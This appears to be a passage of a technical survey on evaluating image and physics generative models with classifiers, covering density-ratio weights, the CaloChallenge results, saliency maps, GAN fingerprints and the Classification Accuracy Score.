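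The size of a change in pixel values is a poor guide to its importance. In an image of 65,536 pixels, changing every pixel by one grey level gives the same Euclidean distance as changing one pixel by 256 levels, because the square root of 65,536 is 256. An invisible grid that shifts every pixel by one level therefore counts about as much as turning one black pixel white. Limiting the classifier in a feature space avoids this problem but brings back the uncertainty about what the features discard.

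They also suggest using the area under the training curve, which measures how quickly the classifier learns. Suppose a classifier's accuracy after each of four passes through the data is 95%, 100%, 100% and 100% against one model, and 60%, 75%, 90% and 100% against another. Both end at 100%, but the averages are about 99% and 81%, so the second model looks better. This takes little extra computation, since the tester has to train the classifier anyway. But the curve also depends on the network, its learning rate and its random starting weights, so the averages are comparable only if the tester keeps the settings fixed and repeats the training several times. The network may also learn to detect a minor flaw faster than a serious one. For example, it might take one pass to learn to detect a regular grid and twenty to learn to detect a missing subject.

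Rafi and colleagues suggest ranking models by how much detail a tester must remove before detection fails. The less they must remove, the better the model. If failure means that no difference can be detected, the ranking depends on the size of the test set, because a larger set can reveal a smaller difference. With 28,000 images, even a single pixel was enough to detect one. It would work better to count detection as failed when accuracy falls below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 60%. By that standard, StyleGAN2 and LDM pass once their faces are reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, but VD VAE does not.

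The ranking also depends on the kind of detail removed. Of the three models, LDM has the lowest classifier accuracy when faces are shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, but the highest on edge maps. StyleGAN2 does better than VD VAE on shrunken faces and worse on small crops. One accuracy for each kind of abstraction therefore describes a model better than a single rank. Measuring these accuracies takes a lot of training, because the tester needs new classifiers for every model and every abstraction, but they distinguish models for which classifier accuracy is near 100% on the original images.

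Ristori and colleagues keep the saturated classifier and add a second measurement. They use saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influenced the classifier's answer, and combine them with accuracy in one score, where a lower value should mean a more realistic model:

score = a + a¹⁰⁰ × (1 − s)

Here *a* is the accuracy and *s* summarises the strength of the saliency maps. Saliency counts only when accuracy is close to 100%, because the weight a¹⁰⁰ is 0.006 at 95% accuracy, 0.37 at 99% and 0.90 at 99.9%. On all four datasets, models with lower scores fooled people significantly more often. But the correlation was weaker when Ristori and colleagues used a vision transformer as the classifier instead of a convolutional network, and they had to rescale *s* by a different factor for each size of convolutional network. Scores from different classifiers are therefore not comparable.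 Even a small change in accuracy near 99% can move the score as much as a real change in the saliency maps.

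## Using classifier scores to find where the model is wrong

Accuracy and AUC summarise how well a classifier separates real from generated samples, but they don't show which differences it used. In *CaloClouds II*, Buhmann, Gaede and colleagues (2023) compared three versions of a model that imitates a calorimeter, the part of a particle detector that stops particles and measures their energy. A particle entering a calorimeter sets off a cascade of others, called a shower. A classifier given 25 measurements of each shower had an AUC of 0.999 against the original version and 0.928 and 0.923 against the two newer ones. The AUC showed that the newer versions were clearly better, but not why. Buhmann and colleagues had to compare the measurements one at a time, and concluded that the likely reason was a more accurate spread of energy around the shower's axis.

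The classifier's output for each individual sample is more informative. As explained earlier, C(x) can be converted into an estimate of the density ratio:

w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x)) ≈ p(x) / q(x)

Physicists call this ratio a weight. A weight near 1 means the model produces samples like x at about the right rate. A weight of 3 means they are three times as common in the real data as in the model's output, and a weight of 0.2 means the model produces five times as many as it should. Diefenbacher and colleagues expect a good model's weights to form a narrow peak around 1, with tails that fall off quickly. A long tail of large weights suggests that the model misses some structure in the data, and long tails in both directions suggest more widespread errors.

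### Why both sets need scoring

The model in the earlier example never produces beaches, which make up 10% of the real photographs. It produces every other scene slightly too often, so the ideal classifier gives all of its images a weight of 0.9. Someone who scored only the generated images would see a single sharp peak close to 1. Scoring the real images would reveal the missing beaches, which have an infinite weight because the model's density there is zero. The other 90% of the real images also have a weight of 0.9.

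The average weight of the generated images should be 1 if the model can produce every kind of real image. Here it is 0.9, which hints that some kinds are missing. But the average doesn't show which ones, and a small error in the classifier could hide the shortfall. *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks* (Das, Favaro and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends looking for large weights among the real samples and small weights among the generated ones.

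Weights can also correct a model's output through reweighting, which counts each generated sample w(x) times. This can't help the model without beaches, because all its images have the same weight and so their proportions don't change. If the model instead produced beaches 1% of the time, they would have a weight of 10 and everything else about 0.91, so reweighting would restore the correct 10%. However, 10,000 generated images would still contain only about 100 beaches, so any measurement of the beaches would be as noisy as one based on 100 images, even though they count as 1,000.

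In *Know What You Don't Flow*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) use a classifier's weights to train a new model. They start with an approximate model whose density they can calculate, multiply that density by the weights, and train a normalizing flow to match the product. The new model's samples all have equal weight, which makes them more convenient for experiments than a weighted set. Like ordinary reweighting, the method requires the approximate density to already cover everything the true distribution can produce.

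### A dispute over simulated jets

Particle physics is a good setting for testing these ideas. Simulators such as Geant4, which tracks particles through a detector, can supply as much reference data as computing resources allow. Samples also have properties with known physical meaning, such as mass and energy, so physicists can check what the samples with unusual weights have in common.

In *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, Kansal, Li and colleagues (2022) compared several measures of quality on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce in a collision. They made distorted copies of the jets to imitate the faults of generative models. Three of the distortions changed the distribution of jet mass but not the distribution of other properties among jets of the same mass. The other four altered the individual particles.

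For each distortion they trained one classifier on the particles and another on 36 summary quantities calculated from each jet. They also computed a Fréchet distance, which works like FID but here compares those 36 quantities instead of image features:

| Distortion | AUC, particles | AUC, summary quantities | Fréchet distance × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Mass blurred | 0.52 | 0.53 | 20 |
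| Mass blurred and shifted up | 0.54 | 0.55 | 26.6 |
| Upper tail of mass removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| All particle features blurred | 0.97 | 0.84 | 21 |
| One particle angle blurred | 0.81 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| Particle momenta blurred | 0.93 | 0.74 | 2.3 |
| Particle momenta shifted up | 0.99 | 0.92 | 29.1 |

The Fréchet distance detected every distortion, including the missing tail, at dozens of standard errors or more. A kernel distance, which compares averages of many functions of the same quantities, was less sensitive but still detected most of them. Kansal and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were not sensitive to the changes in mass.

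They had other objections too. It is hard to know which features a neural network has used, its score depends on the architecture and the random starting weights, and training is slow. Each generative model also needs its own classifier, so comparing two models' AUCs means comparing the results of two different tests.

The conclusion about sensitivity is too strong for the two blurred distributions. Kansal and colleagues did not measure how much the AUC varies by chance, and they acknowledged that the classifier test, as physicists were using it, included no method for doing so. With 10,000 jets of each kind, the AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so 0.52 would be almost five standard deviations above the 0.5 expected by chance.

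The missing tail is harder to detect from the AUC, however good the classifier is. As with the missing beaches, the best possible AUC exceeds one half by only half the missing fraction, so it is 0.505 for a tail containing 1% of the jets. The Fréchet distance depends on how extreme the missing jets are as well as how many there are, because the heaviest jets have an outsized effect on averages and spreads. This is also why the distance is about the same for the missing tail and the blurred momenta, while the particle classifier's AUC is 0.50 for the missing tail and 0.93 for the blurred momenta.

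Das and colleagues replied that the AUC was the wrong way to use the classifier. They repeated the three changes to the mass distribution, defining the missing tail as all jets with a relative mass above 0.17. For each distortion, they trained a smaller version of the same particle classifier on 100,000 distorted and 100,000 undistorted jets. Results can vary a lot between trainings when two datasets are this similar, so they trained the network five times, kept the five best versions from each training, and combined the outputs of all 25 versions. They repeated the whole procedure to check that the result was stable.

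With the high-mass tail removed, an ideal classifier would give every jet below the cut the same weight, slightly under 1, and every jet above it an infinite weight. The trained classifier produced a smoother version of this. Nearly all jets had weights close to 1, but the undistorted sample also had a long tail of larger weights, which the distorted sample lacked. Das and colleagues selected the jets with these larger weights and found that they were the heavy ones, even though the AUC was close to 0.5. The weights also located the other two distortions. For the blurred masses, jets with small weights clustered at both ends of the mass range, where the distorted sample had too many jets.

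Gerber and colleagues described an advantage of unbalanced classifiers that also applies here. With 1% of jets missing and 1,000 held-out jets of each kind, the best AUC is less than half a standard deviation above chance. But an ideal classifier would give a very large weight to about ten real jets and no generated ones. If the distributions were the same, ten such jets would all be real only about one time in a thousand.

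Das and colleagues did not calculate p-values for their tails, so their experiment doesn't show whether the weights or the Fréchet distance would need fewer jets to detect a missing tail. They also called the mass distortions highly unrealistic, since a real generative model is unlikely to get only the mass wrong. The experiment does show that a classifier with an AUC near 0.5 may still have learned where the generative model is wrong.

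### Faults that nobody planted

Das and colleagues then applied the method to actual generative models. One was a normalizing flow that simulates photon showers in a three-layer calorimeter. They selected the showers with weights above 1.6 or below 0.6 and looked at where the energy was deposited.

The model produced too few faint showers that left no energy in the last layer, and too many nearly identical ones with a single active cell there. Das and colleagues suspect the noise they add to the data during training, which can push a lone cell just above or below the minimum energy that counts. The model also produced too few showers that start late and leave little energy in the first layer. Photon showers can start late because a photon must first turn into an electron and a positron, whereas a positron starts losing energy immediately. This group was absent when they tested a model of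 positron showers, as the physics would suggest.

Another model generated collisions that produce a Z boson and up to three jets. An older version made the peak in the Z boson's mass too wide, and the weights were about 1.5 at the peak and 0.6 to 0.8 on either side. A newer version reproduced the peak much better, but the weights showed other problems. Das and colleagues found that at least 95% of events with weights below 0.06 had two jets closer together than real events allow. The large and small weights also showed an error in the mass of the third jet, which physicists don't usually check for this kind of model.

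The method worked less well for showers from pions, which interact with atomic nuclei in more complicated ways. The weights were far from 1 across most of the data and were hard to trace to particular features. Weights are most useful when a model is largely right and its faults are concentrated in a few places.

### Checking the weights

All of this depends on how accurately the classifier has learned the density ratio. For collisions with few particles, Das and colleagues estimate that the typical error in a generative model's density is around 1% for normalizing flows and 10% for GANs, and they expect a classifier to learn the ratio to within about 0.1%. If the classifier's errors were as large as the generative model's, the weights would mostly reflect the classifier's mistakes.

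One way to check the weights is to plot a calibration curve. The tester takes equally large held-out sets of real and generated samples and groups the samples by weight. If the weights are correct, the group with weights near 2 should contain about twice as many real samples as generated ones. The curve plots the observed ratio in each group against the predicted ratio.

Das and colleagues showed why calibration matters by training a classifier on two sets of Geant4 showers from the same distribution, so the correct weight was 1 everywhere. As the network overfitted, its weights spread increasingly far from 1, even on test data, which would have suggested faults that did not exist. The test AUC stayed at 0.5 throughout and did not reveal the problem. The calibration curve revealed it by showing that samples with large weights were no more likely to come from one set than the other. Most of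 the classifiers in their main experiments were well calibrated, although the one for positron showers was less reliable at small weights.

The other check is a closure test. The tester reweights the generated samples and compares their histograms with those of real samples, one measurement at a time, such as jet mass. Diefenbacher and colleagues take any visible mismatch as a sign that the classifier is unreliable, but the generative model can also cause one. If the model never produces some kind of sample, even perfect weights can't restore it.

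A classifier can pass both checks without having learned anything. In the synthetic table described earlier, every column had been shuffled separately, which produced rows such as retired six-year-olds. A classifier that gives every row in that table a weight of 1 is perfectly calibrated, because there are as many real rows as shuffled ones. It also passes the closure test, because each column already has the right distribution. The true weights are far from 1, but the error shows up only in combinations of columns. Diefenbacher and colleagues also note that when separate measurements agree in the closure test, this doesn't guarantee the right ratio in the full data. Comparing pairs of measurements would expose the error in this table, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to check them all. It is therefore still necessary to plant a known fault, as described earlier.

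### The CaloChallenge

The largest comparison of generative models by classifier is a contest that physicists launched in 2022 to find faster ways to simulate calorimeters. In *CaloChallenge 2022*, Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues (2024) evaluated 31 submissions, including GANs, variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and diffusion models. The contest had four datasets of showers, and not every submission covered all four. The calorimeter was divided into 368 cells for photons, 533 for pions, and 6,480 and 40,500 for two sets of electron showers.

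The organisers trained ten classifiers for each submission and averaged their AUCs, once with the energy in every cell as input and once with summary quantities such as the width of the shower. For the electron showers, they also used a convolutional network, which can use the positions of the cells.

On photon showers, the best submissions were diffusion models and normalizing flows, with AUCs of around 0.6. By the formula given earlier, this implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.11. Electron showers were much harder to imitate. On those with 40,500 cells, the convolutional network had an AUC of essentially 1 against all but three submissions, so it could not rank the rest, though a simpler network still gave them different scores. GANs and variational autoencoders generally had the worst AUCs but were among the fastest models.

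The diffusion model CaloDiffusion was among the leading entries on all four datasets. Amram and Pedro (2023), in *Denoising diffusion models with geometry adaptation for high fidelity calorimeter simulation*, had described its showers as "nearly indistinguishable" from the full simulation, but the classifiers could still distinguish them from Geant4's.

In the contest, a classifier could also separate Geant4's training set from its test set on pion showers, so even a perfect copy of the training data would not have reached an AUC of 0.5. The two sets came from slightly different versions of the software. The organisers considered the difference too small to matter for physics, but they would not have known its effect on the AUC without comparing the two sets this way.

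The other warning is that the classifiers can miss real differences. For several submissions, the AUC was higher with the summary quantities than with the full cell energies. That would be impossible for ideal classifiers, since summarising data can't add information, so the networks given the full data had missed some differences.

The organisers also ran a multi-class comparison to address the objection that a different classifier scores each model. They trained a single classifier to identify which submission had produced a shower, and checked that it could do this for new showers from each submission. They then gave it Geant4 showers, which were not in its training data, and recorded the average log probability it assigned to each submission. Geant4's showers most resembled those from the submission with the highest average.

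This ranking mostly agreed with the separate AUCs, and the organisers concluded that developers can use an ordinary real-versus-generated classifier without collecting their rivals' samples. The multi-class score shows which submission is closest to Geant4 but not how close, and it depends on which other submissions are included. If two submissions were identical, the classifier would have to divide the probability between them, and both would score lower than either would alone. This could matter because some teams entered a model together with a faster version trained to imitate it.

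The contest also complicates the earlier dispute. The Fréchet and kernel distances broadly agreed with the AUCs, but on photon showers the kernel distance could not distinguish some submissions from Geant4, while the AUC and the Fréchet distance showed that even the best of them differed from it.

### Saliency maps

Physicists can plot weights against mass or energy, but photographs don't come with measurements like these. A tester can instead sort held-out real photographs by weight and look at those with the largest weights, which may all show beaches. If the fault is in the texture of the generated images, looking at whole pictures may not reveal it, but a saliency map can show which pixels influenced the classifier's output.

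Ristori and colleagues, whose score was described earlier, make their maps with a technique called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline picture and gradually changes it into the image under test. At each step it measures how much the classifier's output F would respond to a small change in each pixel. For pixel i, with value x_i in the image and b_i in the baseline, the result is

saliency of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the way

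A pixel therefore gets a large value if it differs from the baseline and the classifier is sensitive to it. Since each classifier learns the traces of one generator, the map can highlight the textures and irregular outlines typical of that generator.

The quality of the maps depends on the technique. Ristori and colleagues also tried three methods that trace the classifier's answer to its internal layers. These typically divide a large image into a grid of only 7 by 7 blocks, and they tended to highlight the centre regardless of which generator had made the image. Two pixel-by-pixel methods gave more detailed maps, and the scores based on them agreed well with human judgements.

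These maps give limited evidence about where the images are flawed. Ristori and colleagues computed their score by taking the median saliency over all the pixels in each image and then averaging over images, so the score measures how strong the maps are but not which regions they highlight. They compared the maps themselves only by eye. They did not test whether repairing the highlighted regions would fool the classifier, or whether people notice flaws in the same places.

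Among classifiers that recognised only their own generator's images, saliency tended to be stronger for generators that people found more convincing, so a strong saliency map doesn't mean the generator is bad. The relationship was weaker for classifiers that also recognised images from other generators.

The method requires a new classifier for every generator, trained on 45,000 real and 45,000 generated images. Training each classifier took about 35 minutes on one graphics card, which is practical for comparing finished generators but slow for checking a generator repeatedly during its training. A saliency map can only highlight what is in an image, so if a generator never produces beaches, maps of its images will not show that beaches are missing.

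## Testing diversity with classifiers of image content

A more direct way to find out whether beaches are missing is to label the generated images and count them. Santurkar and colleagues used a content classifier to do the labelling, so nobody had to look through thousands of pictures. They also trained content classifiers on generated images and tested them on real ones, to look for lost variety within a class. They ran these experiments on DCGAN and four other GANs:

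- WGAN, which trains its generator to reduce an estimate of the Wasserstein distance
- ALI, which also trains a network to turn images back into the generator's input
- BEGAN, whose discriminator compresses and reconstructs images
- Improved GAN, which uses class labels during training

All five models produced images of 64 by 64 pixels. The training images came from CelebA and from LSUN, a large collection of photographs labelled by scene. BEGAN failed to train properly on LSUN, so its results cover only the CelebA faces.

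### Counting the classes

The test for mode collapse has four steps:

1. Choose a labelled dataset with equal numbers of images in each class, and train a GAN on it without asking for any particular class.
2. Train a content classifier on the same dataset.
3. Generate a large set of images and label them with the classifier.
4. Compare the share of each class with its share in the real data.

Every GAN over-produced some classes and under-produced others, though ALI's output was the most balanced. With three kinds of room (bedrooms, kitchens and classrooms), the GANs' output was fairly balanced, but with five, some kinds almost disappeared. More training did not fix the imbalance. The dominant class kept changing as WGAN and Improved GAN trained, while BEGAN over-produced the same classes throughout. DCGAN did fairly well on faces and badly on rooms, and WGAN did the reverse.

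The classifier's mistakes also affect the shares. It was 93.7% accurate on the five kinds of room. If it mistook 10% of dining rooms for living rooms and made no other errors, a perfect GAN would seem to produce 18% dining rooms and 22% living rooms, instead of 20% of each. The classifier also has to put every garbled image in one of the five classes. Santurkar and colleagues found that different GANs often favoured the same classes, and since one classifier labelled all their output, its errors could be part of the reason. But errors of this size can't explain why a class almost disappears.

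The simplest correction is to compare the classifier's labels for generated images with its labels for held-out real images, because it will make similar mistakes on both. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, using diffusion models trained on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. They generated 10,000 images at a time and measured how much the share of images with each attribute changed between the real and generated images. On CelebA, the average change fell to 0.71 percentage points for attributes that are mostly either present or absent, and to 3.25 points for attributes that are a matter of degree. The figures for DeepFashion were 0.98 and 4.73 points.

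They traced the difference to the classifier's threshold for deciding that an image has an attribute. Suppose the classifier's scores follow a normal distribution, and generated images score 0.1 standard deviations higher than real ones. If the threshold is at the average score, where images are most common, the share of images above it rises by 4 percentage points. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, the share rises by only 0.6 percentage points. The same small error in the generative model can therefore look large or negligible, depending on the attribute.

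For comparison, they also trained BigGAN, a larger and later GAN than the five from 2018. It had bigger changes than their best diffusion model, even though the two scored about equally on a general measure of image quality and variety. Diffusion models thus seem much less prone to this fault, at least when they generate without a prompt. However, counting classes can't show what is missing within a class.

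### Training on generated images

To measure boundary distortion, Santurkar and colleagues used two classes at a time, such as smiling and non-smiling faces:

1. Train one GAN on the smiling faces only, and a second GAN of the same type on the others.
2. Generate equal numbers of images from both. Label each image according to the GAN that made it.
3. Train a content classifier on these images.
4. Train an identical classifier on real images.
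5. Test both on held-out real images and compare their accuracy.

A simple example shows why lost variety might lower the first classifier's accuracy. Suppose the classifier judges smiles by one measurement of the mouth. This measurement averages 0 for non-smiling faces and 3 for smiling ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best cut-off is 1.5, which is right 93.3% of the time. Suppose also that the GAN for smiling faces gets the average right but has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A classifier trained on the generated faces would then learn a best cut-off of about 2.66, which is right 99.8% of the time on those faces. On real faces, the same cut-off misses more than a third of the smiles, and its accuracy falls to 81.5%.

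The relation of labels to inputs, P(Y|X), has changed too, so this is not strictly covariate shift. About 82% of the real faces that measure 2 are smiling, but almost none of the generated faces with that measurement are. Narrowing one class leaves P(Y|X) unchanged only if the classes don't overlap.

Santurkar and colleagues used two content classifiers, a 32-layer ResNet and a linear model, which adds up the pixel values with fixed weights. These are the results for smiling:

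| Training images | Linear model, on its training images | Linear model, on real test images | ResNet, on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156,160 real | 85.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| 610 real | 91.5% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| 305 real | 93.7% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| 152 real | 95.0% | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| 156,160 from WGAN | 96.8% | 83.4% | 65.3% |
| 156,160 from ALI | 94.5% | 80.1% | 55.8% |
| 156,160 from DCGAN | 100.0% | 77.1% | 63.3% |
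| 156,160 from Improved GAN | 100.0% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| 156,160 from BEGAN | 98.5% | 69.5% | 64.1% |

Training the linear model on ALI's images made it about as accurate as training it on 300 real ones, and images from BEGAN and Improved GAN were equivalent to fewer than 152. The ResNet was more accurate after training on 152 real photographs than on 156,160 images from any of the GANs. On bedrooms and kitchens, the ResNet was 99.1% accurate after training on real photographs and 51% to 56% accurate after training on GAN images, about the same as with 49 real photographs.

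Santurkar and colleagues also trained the linear model on ten times as many generated images. On smiling faces, this raised ALI's result from 80.1% to 82.4% and changed the others by at most 0.1 points, so the problem was not a shortage of samples.

Santurkar and colleagues also checked whether the generated faces matched their labels. A classifier trained on real faces predicted the same label for 93% to 98% of them. Since the faces seemed to match their labels, the researchers concluded that the low accuracies probably came from a lack of diversity.

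### When covariate shift harms a classifier

Theory gives a reason to doubt this conclusion, at least for the ResNet. A flexible classifier with enough data learns the right answer for each kind of image separately. If wide smiles are rarer in the training data than they should be, the classifier learns about them more slowly, but the right answer for them does not change.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, made this precise for classifiers trained on generated data. Suppose the generated data have the correct labels and cover everything in the real distribution, and the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is bounded. With high probability, the classifier's error rate on real data then exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most a constant times

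√(ε + r)

Here r shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples. The term ε measures how far the best classifier of the chosen type is from the true P(Y|X), and it doesn't shrink as n grows. A classifier whose type can't express the true relation is called misspecified. The linear model is an example, since it reaches only 85.6% on smiles however much real data it is trained on, compared with the ResNet's 92.4%. A misspecified classifier can't be right everywhere, so training fits it best to the most common images. If the generator produces some images too often, the classifier fits those at the expense of images that are more common in the real data.

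The guarantee also fails if the generator never produces some kinds of real image. Two classifiers can then agree on every image the generator can produce and disagree on all the missing ones, and testing them on more generated images won't reveal which is right. To demonstrate this, Odunlami and colleagues used four recent image generators to make 32,200 counterparts of ImageNet photographs. They then built a classifier to be wrong on 99.25% of the real images but at most 0.5% of the generated ones. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did not behave like this, and those that did better on generated images also tended to do better on real ones.

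If thin tails were the main problem in the 2018 experiments, training on GAN images should have reduced the linear model's accuracy more than the ResNet's. Instead, the ResNet's accuracy fell more. On smiling faces, the linear model lost 2 to 16 points and the ResNet lost 27 to 37. This could be because some kinds of face were missing from the GAN images, but a flaw in the experiment could also explain it.

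### GAN fingerprints

A different GAN produced each class, so every training image labeled "smiling" came from the first GAN. If each GAN leaves its own trace in its images, a classifier can get every training label right from the traces alone, without using the mouth. Real photographs have neither trace, so this method would be useless on them.

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* that GANs leave traces in the images they make. They removed most of the content from each image by subtracting a denoised copy, then averaged what remained over 512 images from the same GAN. The averages settled into stable, nearly periodic patterns, which they called fingerprints. By matching new images to these fingerprints, they could identify almost perfectly which of six ProGANs, which are GANs that learn to make small images first and then larger ones,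 had made an image. One of the six had trained on bedrooms and another on kitchens, as in the LSUN experiment. The method failed for two sets of faces, "male" and "smiling", both from a single generator.

Bedrooms and kitchens also differ in content, and some of that content may survive the subtraction. Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, ruled this out by training ten ProGANs on the same images with different random seeds. A classifier had to decide which of the ten had produced an image, or whether it was real. It was right 99.1% of the time on faces and 97.0% on bedrooms, compared with 9% for guessing, and did almost as well after the images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. When two GANs had the same seed as well as the same training data, the classifier could not tell them apart.

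Neither paper tested the five GANs from 2018, so this shows only that the shortcut was probably available. The ResNet's results on men's and women's faces suggest that it used the shortcut. After training on WGAN's images, it classified real faces with 50.0% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Yet a classifier trained on real faces agreed with 98.3% of WGAN's labels, and the linear model reached 84.0% after training on the same images. The images therefore contained the information needed to tell men from women, but the ResNet learned something else.

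The linear model may also have used fingerprints. Its training accuracy on DCGAN's smiling and non-smiling faces was 100%, even with 1.56 million images. A model with about 12,000 weights can't memorise that many labels, so a weighted sum of pixels must separate the two GANs' output perfectly. On real faces, the linear model's accuracy at telling smiling from non-smiling was only 86%. A lack of borderline smiles would make the GANs' classes easier to separate, but so would a fixed pattern in each GAN's images.

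Separate generators don't always cause this problem. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* used a similar test on small grayscale images of ten kinds of clothing. In the best of eight training runs, a classifier trained on images from ten separate GANs was 84.4% accurate on real images, compared with 78.6% for one trained on images from a single GAN that could make all ten kinds, and 87.1% for one trained on real images. The shapes of the clothes may be as easy for a classifier to learn as a generator's fingerprint.

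Santurkar and colleagues did not run a simple control, which would be to train a second pair of GANs with new random seeds and test the ResNet on their output. The ResNet would do well on the new images if it had learned to recognise smiles, but would fail if it had learned the original GANs' fingerprints.

### The 2018 results after this objection

This problem doesn't affect the class counts, because the classifier behind them was trained only on real images and all the generated images came from one GAN. It also doesn't affect the experiment on a simple Gaussian distribution, which measured the lost variety directly.

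These results don't establish that a GAN's output is only as diverse as a few hundred real images. They show how useful the images were for training these classifiers, but part of the shortfall may come from fingerprints rather than a lack of diversity. Adding more generated images didn't help, but that doesn't settle the question, because a fingerprint is present in every new image too. High scores are easier to interpret. On men's and women's faces, the linear model scored 86.7% with ALI's images and 88.8% with real ones, so ALI preserved nearly everything that a linear model can use for this task.

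The label check gives evidence of lost variety that fingerprints can't easily explain. The classifier trained on real faces agreed with the given labels for 92.4% of real test faces, presumably because some smiles are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. A perfect pair of GANs would produce such faces at the same rate and also score 92.4%. All five GANs scored higher, up to 98.4%, and they also scored higher than real images on men's and women's faces. The GANs apparently made too few borderline faces, which is called boundary distortion. For bedrooms and kitchens, agreement was 84% to 94%, compared with 98% for real photographs, so poor image quality was probably also at fault there.

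Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge some limits. Both procedures need labelled data, and a GAN that had memorised its training set would pass. The accuracies depend on the type of classifier, although the GANs ranked similarly when the researchers used other networks. The second procedure might also miss lost variety that doesn't matter for the chosen task. For example, a classifier could still learn to recognise smiles from the images of a GAN that never produces hats. The researchers reply that the GAN is trained without information about which task the tester will choose, so good results suggest that it has reproduced the whole boundary. That argument is stronger if the tester tries many tasks.

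### Classification Accuracy Score

Using a single generator for all classes removes the easiest shortcut. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested generators that take a class as input and produce an image of it. They replaced every training image in ImageNet with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the result, and measured its accuracy on real images, which they called the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). They counted at least four independent inventions of this kind of test, including the 2018 procedure.

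Real images gave an accuracy of 73.1%. Images from BigGAN-deep, then among the best GANs, gave 42.7%, a relative drop of 42%. The 27.9% drop reported in the paper's abstract is in how often the right class was among the classifier's top five guesses. Images from VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into discrete codes and learns to generate new codes, gave 54.8%.

BigGAN-deep has a setting called truncation that restricts the random inputs, making images more convincing but less varied. With strong truncation, CAS fell to 5.1%. The same trained generator made the images with and without strong truncation, so the drop in CAS must come mainly from reduced variety.

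In the other experiment, Ravuri and Vinyals used VQ-VAE-2 to compress and reconstruct the real training images. The reconstructions contain any traces the decoder leaves but keep the variety of the originals. A classifier trained on them reached 69.9% accuracy, only 3.2 points below one trained on the real images. Most of the 18-point gap for newly generated images must therefore come from their content rather than from traces left by the decoder. A trace that is the same in every class does little harm because it doesn't help the classifier predict the label.

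CAS can also be calculated separately for each class. A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. For six classes, including red foxes and strawberries, it was slightly more accurate than a classifier trained on real images. A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised at least some of the real images in every class.

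A good classification accuracy score (CAS) is weaker evidence than a bad one. A generator that copies its training set gets the same CAS as real data. A generator that produces perfect images half the time and random noise the other half can also get that score, because the noise may not affect how the classifier labels real images. A real-versus-generated classifier would easily detect the noise.

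### Newer image generators

*Conditional Generation from Unconditional Diffusion Models using Denoiser Representations* (2023) used CAS to compare ways of making a diffusion model produce a chosen class. Its own method scored highest, with 45.1% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They prompted each model with the names of 200 ImageNet classes, generated 500 images per class, and trained a ResNet-50 on them. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs declined consistently from the older models to the newer ones, even though the newer models follow prompts better and make more attractive pictures.

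Adamkiewicz and colleagues found two causes. Classifiers that saw only depth maps, which keep shapes and discard texture, lost less accuracy than classifiers that saw only 9-by-9-pixel patches, so texture was a larger problem than shape. The newer models' images also covered less of the range of real photographs. Detailed captions written from the real training images improved the results, so part of the missing variety comes from short prompts rather than from limits on what the model can produce.

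These models were not built to reproduce ImageNet, so the experiment has the same limitation as the tests on GenImage described earlier. It shows that the prompt "a photo of a spatula" produces a narrower set of pictures than ImageNet contains, but not how well any of the models learned its own training data.

Generated images can also be added to real ones, with mixed results. Ravuri and Vinyals found that most additions made the classifier worse, but BigGAN-deep's least varied images improved it by about 0.2%. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) derives a bound on the error that rises with the total variation distance between real and generated images and falls as the training set grows. But this distance can overstate the harm. It is 1, its maximum, for a generator that leaves a faint grid on every image, though the experiment with reconstructions suggests that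 such images could be almost as useful as real ones.

### Where the two kinds of test disagree

*Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) reports both kinds of test for the same generators. Its Quality score is the performance of a content classifier trained on generated data, divided by that of one trained on real data. Its Indistinguishability score is 1 when a real-versus-generated classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and for handwritten digits. The last column shows Indistinguishability converted back into the real-versus-generated classifier's accuracy.

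| Dataset | Generator | Quality | Accuracy, real versus generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model (DDPM) | 0.94 | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2, small version | 0.88 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | DCGAN | 0.67 | 77.5% |
| Digits | Diffusion model (DDPM) | 0.97 | 93.5% |
| Digits | Variational autoencoder | 0.97 | 100% |
| Digits | DCGAN | 0.56 | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, DCGAN's images were the hardest to tell from real ones among nine generators, but they were the worst training data. On digits, the variational autoencoder's images were always recognisable as generated, yet they were as good for training as the diffusion model's.

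A flaw that marks every image but leaves the digit readable would produce the second disagreement. The first could arise if DCGAN often drew the wrong class. A real-versus-generated classifier isn't given the class labels, so it can't detect that a picture labelled "cat" shows a dog. Simionescu and Costa confirmed this in a controlled experiment, where flipping labels lowered Quality but had little consistent effect on Indistinguishability. They did not establish whether DCGAN often drew the wrong class.

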